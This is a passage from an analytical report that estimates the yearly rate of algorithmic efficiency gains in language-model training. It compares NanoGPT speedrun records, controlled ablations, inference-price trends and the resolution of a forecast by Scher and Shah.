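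One early entry reached a loss of 3.2818 after training on 5 billion tokens, while the baseline reached 3.2847 after 10 billion. The two models had about the same number of parameters, so the entry used about half the training compute. Contestants publish the code for every record, so nobody has to estimate compute from chip-hours or guess at undisclosed training data.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 NanoGPT speedrun records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. This averages about 6.5× a year, but the pace was very uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and then made little progress until July. Training therefore sped up by about 58× a year in the first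 eight months and 1.9× a year in the following fourteen.

Most of the early gains came from catching up with existing work. The starting code was close to a 2019 design, and the contestants could apply five years of published work to it within months. By METR's classification, methods taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total gain, and existing ideas that contestants modified substantially contributed a factor of 3.0. Ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6, or about 1.3× a year.

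Spreading the 31× over the seven years since GPT-2 gives a more sensible long-term rate of 1.6× a year. Separate analyses by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, cited by METR, both find yearly gains of 1.6× to 1.7× in training compute. Their totals since 2019 differ much more, at 707× for Whitfill and about 75× for Gundlach. Whitfill's total is for training time on fixed hardware and includes software that makes the chips work faster, while Gundlach's is a reduction in cost.

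Training can get faster without using fewer operations, for example if the chips are idle less. This seems to have mattered little in the contest. Factors other than fewer operations account for only about 1.1× of the speedup, according to estimates made with the help of AI coding tools.

The contest keeps the data fixed, so its rate excludes gains from better data. Karpathy's reproduction matched GPT-2's accuracy on HellaSwag with less than a tenth of the training tokens. As a rough correction, multiplying by ten raises the seven-year total to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. But GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text around ten times, so much of that factor may reflect wasteful repetition. The correction also depends on a single benchmark, which the newer data may happen to suit.

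### Tuning to a fixed target

Contestants shorten each entry's training until the model only just reaches the target. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a record-setting team's account, describes a small change to the model's attention layers, found after dozens of failed experiments. The change improved the model enough for the team to drop 30 training steps, and the record fell by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

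This is a good way to measure how much compute a better method saves. But the dozens of records were all judged against the same target at the same model size, so some of the tricks may work only there. Keller Jordan, who started the contest, has said that some are unlikely to help larger models. Others clearly do help, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the third record and later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gains in a second contest, which uses a 350-million-parameter model, have been similar, though slightly smaller.

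The speedrun does not agree closely with the ablations. A steady 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2023 implies a total gain of nearly 7×, while Gundlach's experiments predict 2.85×. He suspects that over-tuning explains part of the difference and that his team also missed some real improvements.

### Why controlled rates are lower

| Experiment | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer, extended to 2023 frontier compute | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
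| Newer recipes on the same data | 2019–2025 | 1.24× |
| Newer data with the same recipe | 2019–2025 | 1.51× |
| Newer recipes and data together | 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Speedrun, same data | 2019–2026 | 1.6× to 1.7× |
| Speedrun, with a rough allowance for better data | 2019–2026 | 2.2× |

All of these rates are below the 3× a year that people usually cite, and far below 16× or 60×. Mistaken compute figures cannot explain the gap, since the experimenters know how much compute each run used. For small models trained on public data with public methods, progress of around 1.6× a year is better supported than any figure in the observational studies.

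Over six years, though, 3× a year compounds to about 730×, nearly fifty times the 15× for the newest recipe and data. Some of the difference may be error in the observational estimates, including the selection bias that Whitfill described, and some is probably real progress that small experiments miss.

Scale is the most obvious possible explanation for the gap, and the LSTM results show that it can matter a great deal. But gains could also shrink at larger scales. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many improvements look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones, according to Epoch AI. None of these experiments include post-training, though it may do little for models this small. Its absence helps explain the gap to estimates based on the benchmark scores of finished models, but not the gap to Ho and colleagues' 3×, which also excludes post-training. Outsiders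 also can't test methods that AI companies keep private.

Larger experiments would settle part of this. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP takes about seven hours on one H100, and a run of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 hours. A well-funded laboratory could afford a few runs of the larger size, but repeating the full grid of seven recipes and seven data sets at that scale would take about 3.4 million H100-hours.

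## Combining estimates and testing them on later models

The small experiments point to progress of about 1.6× a year, while studies of released models point to 3× or much more. Averaging these estimates would give a single figure, but it would reduce only the errors that the estimates don't share.

### Averaging estimates that share data

Suppose that each of n estimates has an error with variance σ² on the logarithmic scale, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average is

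σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of five independent estimates, each with variance σ², has a variance of 0.2σ². If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5 = 0.68 times σ². The five are then equivalent to about 1.5 independent estimates, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.7.

For example, suppose that every estimate is 10× a year with a standard error of 0.4 orders of magnitude. The one-standard-error range for a single estimate is 4× to 25×. Averaging five independent estimates narrows it to 6.6× to 15×, but if the estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging narrows it only to 4.7× to 21×.

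The correlation of 0.6 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the actual value. The actual correlation is unlikely to be near zero, because several of the estimates share Epoch AI's compute figures, and Meta's Llama 3.1 models appear both in Scher's data and in those of Ho and colleagues (2025). The 2024 study used mostly other data, so its errors should be less correlated with those of the other estimates.

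Correlated estimates also tend to agree, whether or not they are right. At a correlation of 0.6, the typical gap between two estimates is about 37% smaller than if they were independent.

The geometric mean of the five main estimates' central figures is about 6.6× a year, using Scher's overall judgement of 20×. This average is hard to interpret because it combines estimates for pre-training alone with estimates for all training, and estimates of catch-up progress with estimates of progress at the frontier. Anson Ho's figure also already reflects the other four.

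Tadepalli is more careful about the interval. He gives half the weight to an estimate from inference prices (3.2× a year) and a sixth each to the 2024 pre-training study (2.7×), a study of computer vision (2.5×) and the part of Gundlach's ablation results that does not depend on scale (1.09×). The weighted average of their logarithms gives his 2.5×. He also averages the spreads of the four sources, which in effect treats their errors as perfectly correlated, so pooling them does not make the result more precise.

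Even so, his 95% range of about 1.5× to 7.5× excludes one of his four inputs, 1.09×. Averaging the spreads accounts for the uncertainty within each source but ignores the disagreement between them. If he had drawn each simulated rate from one of the four sources, chosen with the same weights, the range would have been roughly 1.07× to 12×.

### From fitted results to overall judgements

Ho and Scher each published an overall estimate based on judgement rather than a formula. Ho started from pre-training estimates that he summarises as "several times per year". In his Epoch AI article, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but cites the agreement between methods, results from computer vision and statements from AI companies as reasons to believe the figure is roughly the right size.

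Ho's best guess of 10× a year also covers post-training, for which nobody has fitted a trend. Going from 6× to 10× implies that post-training adds a factor of about 1.7 a year, and going from 3× to 10× implies 3.3. The only yearly figure for post-training in his survey is an informal 3× from Anthropic. The company gives no reasoning for this figure, and Ho doubts it was meant to be taken seriously. The increase to 10× is therefore mostly judgement, as is the 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho says his answer might change from day to day.

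Scher started from his fitted results of 16× and 60×. He had previously believed the figure was 3× a year, but decided he should have expected a higher one because the 3× left out post-training. Slower falls in inference prices led him to lower his estimate slightly. He settled on 20× for catch-up over the past couple of years and the next year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The fits support a figure well above 3×, but he chose 20× and the width of the interval by judgment.

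Both intervals are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, extending a factor of 5 above and below the central estimate for Ho and a factor of 10 for Scher. If each man's beliefs are normally distributed on that scale, Ho gives a 17% chance that the rate is below 3× and Scher gives 15%. They differ much more on the chance of a rate above 60×, which is 8% for Ho and 27% for Scher. Some of that difference is reasonable, because Scher is estimating only catch-up.

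### What inference prices add

The price of running a model offers a partly separate check because it does not depend on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the lowest available prices for each model from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

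This method accounts for newer models writing longer answers. Scher looked only at the price per token and found that it fell by a factor of about 82 a year, but he defers to Gundlach and colleagues on the cost of whole tasks.

Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. To separate better methods from shrinking profit margins, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They then divided by 1.43 to remove yearly hardware improvement. The table gives yearly rates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

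| Benchmark | Price fall, leading models | Leading open-weight models, without hardware gains | All open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 0.85× (0.4× to 1.7×) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) | 1.9× (1.0× to 3.6×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32×) | Too few models | Too few models |

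Gundlach and colleagues take their headline figure of 5× to 10× a year from the first column and their estimate of about 3× a year for algorithmic efficiency from the second. The 3× estimate depends on selecting the leading models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score did not clearly fall after adjusting for hardware. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed.

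The estimated rate also depends on the direction of the fit. For their main results, they predicted price from score and date, but they also predicted score from price and date for another purpose. The coefficients from this second fit imply that prices fell 16× a year on GPQA and 29× on AIME, more than twice as fast as in the main results. With noisy data, the first kind of fit tends to underestimate how fast prices fell, and the second tends to overestimate it.

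The price estimates share several weaknesses with the training estimates:

- The benchmarks are public, so contamination or practice on similar questions can raise newer models' scores.
- The scores and token counts come from Epoch AI, and the prices come from Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company whose capability index Scher used.
- Following the cheapest models favours those with unusually low recorded prices, just as Scher's lines favour understated compute.

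Contamination could greatly inflate the estimated rate of progress. On GPQA, a tenfold increase in price is associated with a 0.57 increase in the log-odds of a correct answer. If contamination raised the newest models' accuracy from 60% to 65%, their log-odds would rise by 0.21, the same increase associated with a 2.4-fold higher price. If this inflation built up over the 19 months of data, it would multiply the estimated yearly rate by roughly 1.5 to 1.7, so a true rate of 2× could look like 3.2×.

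Lower running costs also don't have to mean lower training costs, since a developer can spend more on training to save on inference. The similarity between the 3× figures for inference and pre-training is therefore weak confirmation. Still, the price data are some evidence that fast progress is not only an artefact of bad compute figures.

Gundlach and colleagues also compare their result with energy measurements. Excluding hardware improvements, these show a 3.1× gain from 2023 to 2025, or only about 1.8× a year.

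### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

Researchers who resample a data set have usually seen its models before they choose their thresholds, filters and weights. A forecast about future models is a stronger test because the forecaster has to set the target and the interval before anyone knows the result. It also tests whether the trend continues, which researchers have to assume when they resample.

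Scher made such a forecast from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 29 September 2025. The model scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026, the least training compute used by any model to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. These figures come from dividing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's compute by his estimate of 20× a year and by the ends of that estimate's interval, 2× and 200×.

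He offered to bet on it, but Shah replied that settling a bet would take too much of his time and gave his own forecast instead, taking Scher's data "at face value without checking". Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP (80% interval 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴), a fall of about 13× (3.8× to 63×). Although they had argued at length about method, their central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6. Shah added that he expects this target to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

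The table shows what different yearly rates would mean for the two forecasts.

| Yearly rate | Least compute at the deadline (FLOP) | Inside Scher's interval | Inside Shah's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 3× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| 6× | 6.3 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| 20× | 1.9 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes |
| 60× | 6.3 × 10²² | Yes | Yes |

Almost any published rate is consistent with Scher's interval, so a result inside it would do little to show which rate is right. The interval score is a standard way to compare such forecasts. For an 80% interval, it is the width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside, and lower is better. In orders of magnitude, Scher's interval is 2.0 wide and Shah's is 1.22. Scher's would therefore score better only if the required compute fell by less than about 3.2× or by more than about 76×.

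The test gives only one data point, and it can't detect contamination. If newer models' scores keep inflating at the same pace, a forecast based on inflated scores will look accurate.

### Resolving the forecasts after the index changed

The deadline has passed, but no one appears to have published an evaluation of either forecast yet. One obstacle is that a score of 65 no longer represents the same performance. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis moved from version 3.0 of its index to version 4.0 in January 2026. The leading model scored 60 in June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 63 in its August update. At the end of September, after further changes, the leading model scored 58. Taken literally, the forecasts can't be scored, because no model scored 65 at the deadline.

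Rescaling the threshold in proportion, to 65 × 50/73 = 44.5, would not be fair either, because the tests changed. Only three of the ten tests in version 3.0 (SciCode, a long-document test and Humanity's Last Exam) were still in the index at the deadline. The current version, 5.0.1, has none of the ten. Newer versions give more weight to long tasks done with tools, and two models that scored the same on the old tests may score very differently on these tasks.

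A fair resolution would need someone to:

- run DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp again on the ten original tests, with the original prompts and weights, and move the threshold if its score is no longer 65.9
- run the most efficient models released by the deadline in the same way
- accept only compute figures that Epoch AI grades "Confident" or "Likely", as Scher did, and check the winning model's figure by hand
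- report the result as an upper limit, since a more efficient model may have no published compute figure.

The first step is difficult because in August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade answers on two of the original tests. The person resolving the forecasts would need the old graders or evidence that the new ones grade the same way.

An easier option is to find the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on another scale. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists its score as 144 on Epoch's capability index, which is designed to compare models that took different tests. Another possible scale is the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use at the deadline. Raschka (2026) keeps a copy of that index's scores from 24 October in an online gallery of models. Either scale would test a slightly different forecast from the one Scher and Shah made.

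The missing compute figures may be a bigger problem than the scale. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. He gives no figure for its training compute. If all 27 billion parameters are active and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, training would have taken 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used only 1.3 times as much. But Qwen 3.8 27B may be far above the threshold, in which case a much smaller model could also reach it.

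For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, Scher's central forecast allows about 1.8 billion active parameters, and Shah's about 2.8 billion. Testing the forecasts therefore roughly means checking whether anyone had trained a model that small to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by the deadline.

Repeating the comparison on private tests would also help, since most of the version 3.0 tests have long been public. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of held-out tests in its index to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. If a small model matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the old tests but fell well behind on held-out tests of similar difficulty, the apparent saving would come partly from contamination or from practice on the old tests.

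### What to report with a rate

Unlike many estimates, Scher's includes enough detail for others to check and dispute the result. Without that detail, a rate is hard to compare with others. Anyone reporting a rate should specify whether it describes catch-up or the frontier, then give at least the five items below. The right-hand column gives them for Scher's fitted results.

| What to state | Scher's fitted results |
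|---|---|
| The models used | 80 models at the lowest threshold, with between one and eight setting the trend at each threshold |
| The source of the compute figures | Epoch AI, graded "Confident" or "Likely", with a few corrections by hand; mostly pre-training only |
| The resampling unit | Single models, removed one at a time |
| The held-out result | None |
| The range across methods | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean); the median runs from 13× to 70× with stricter or looser rules for compute figures |
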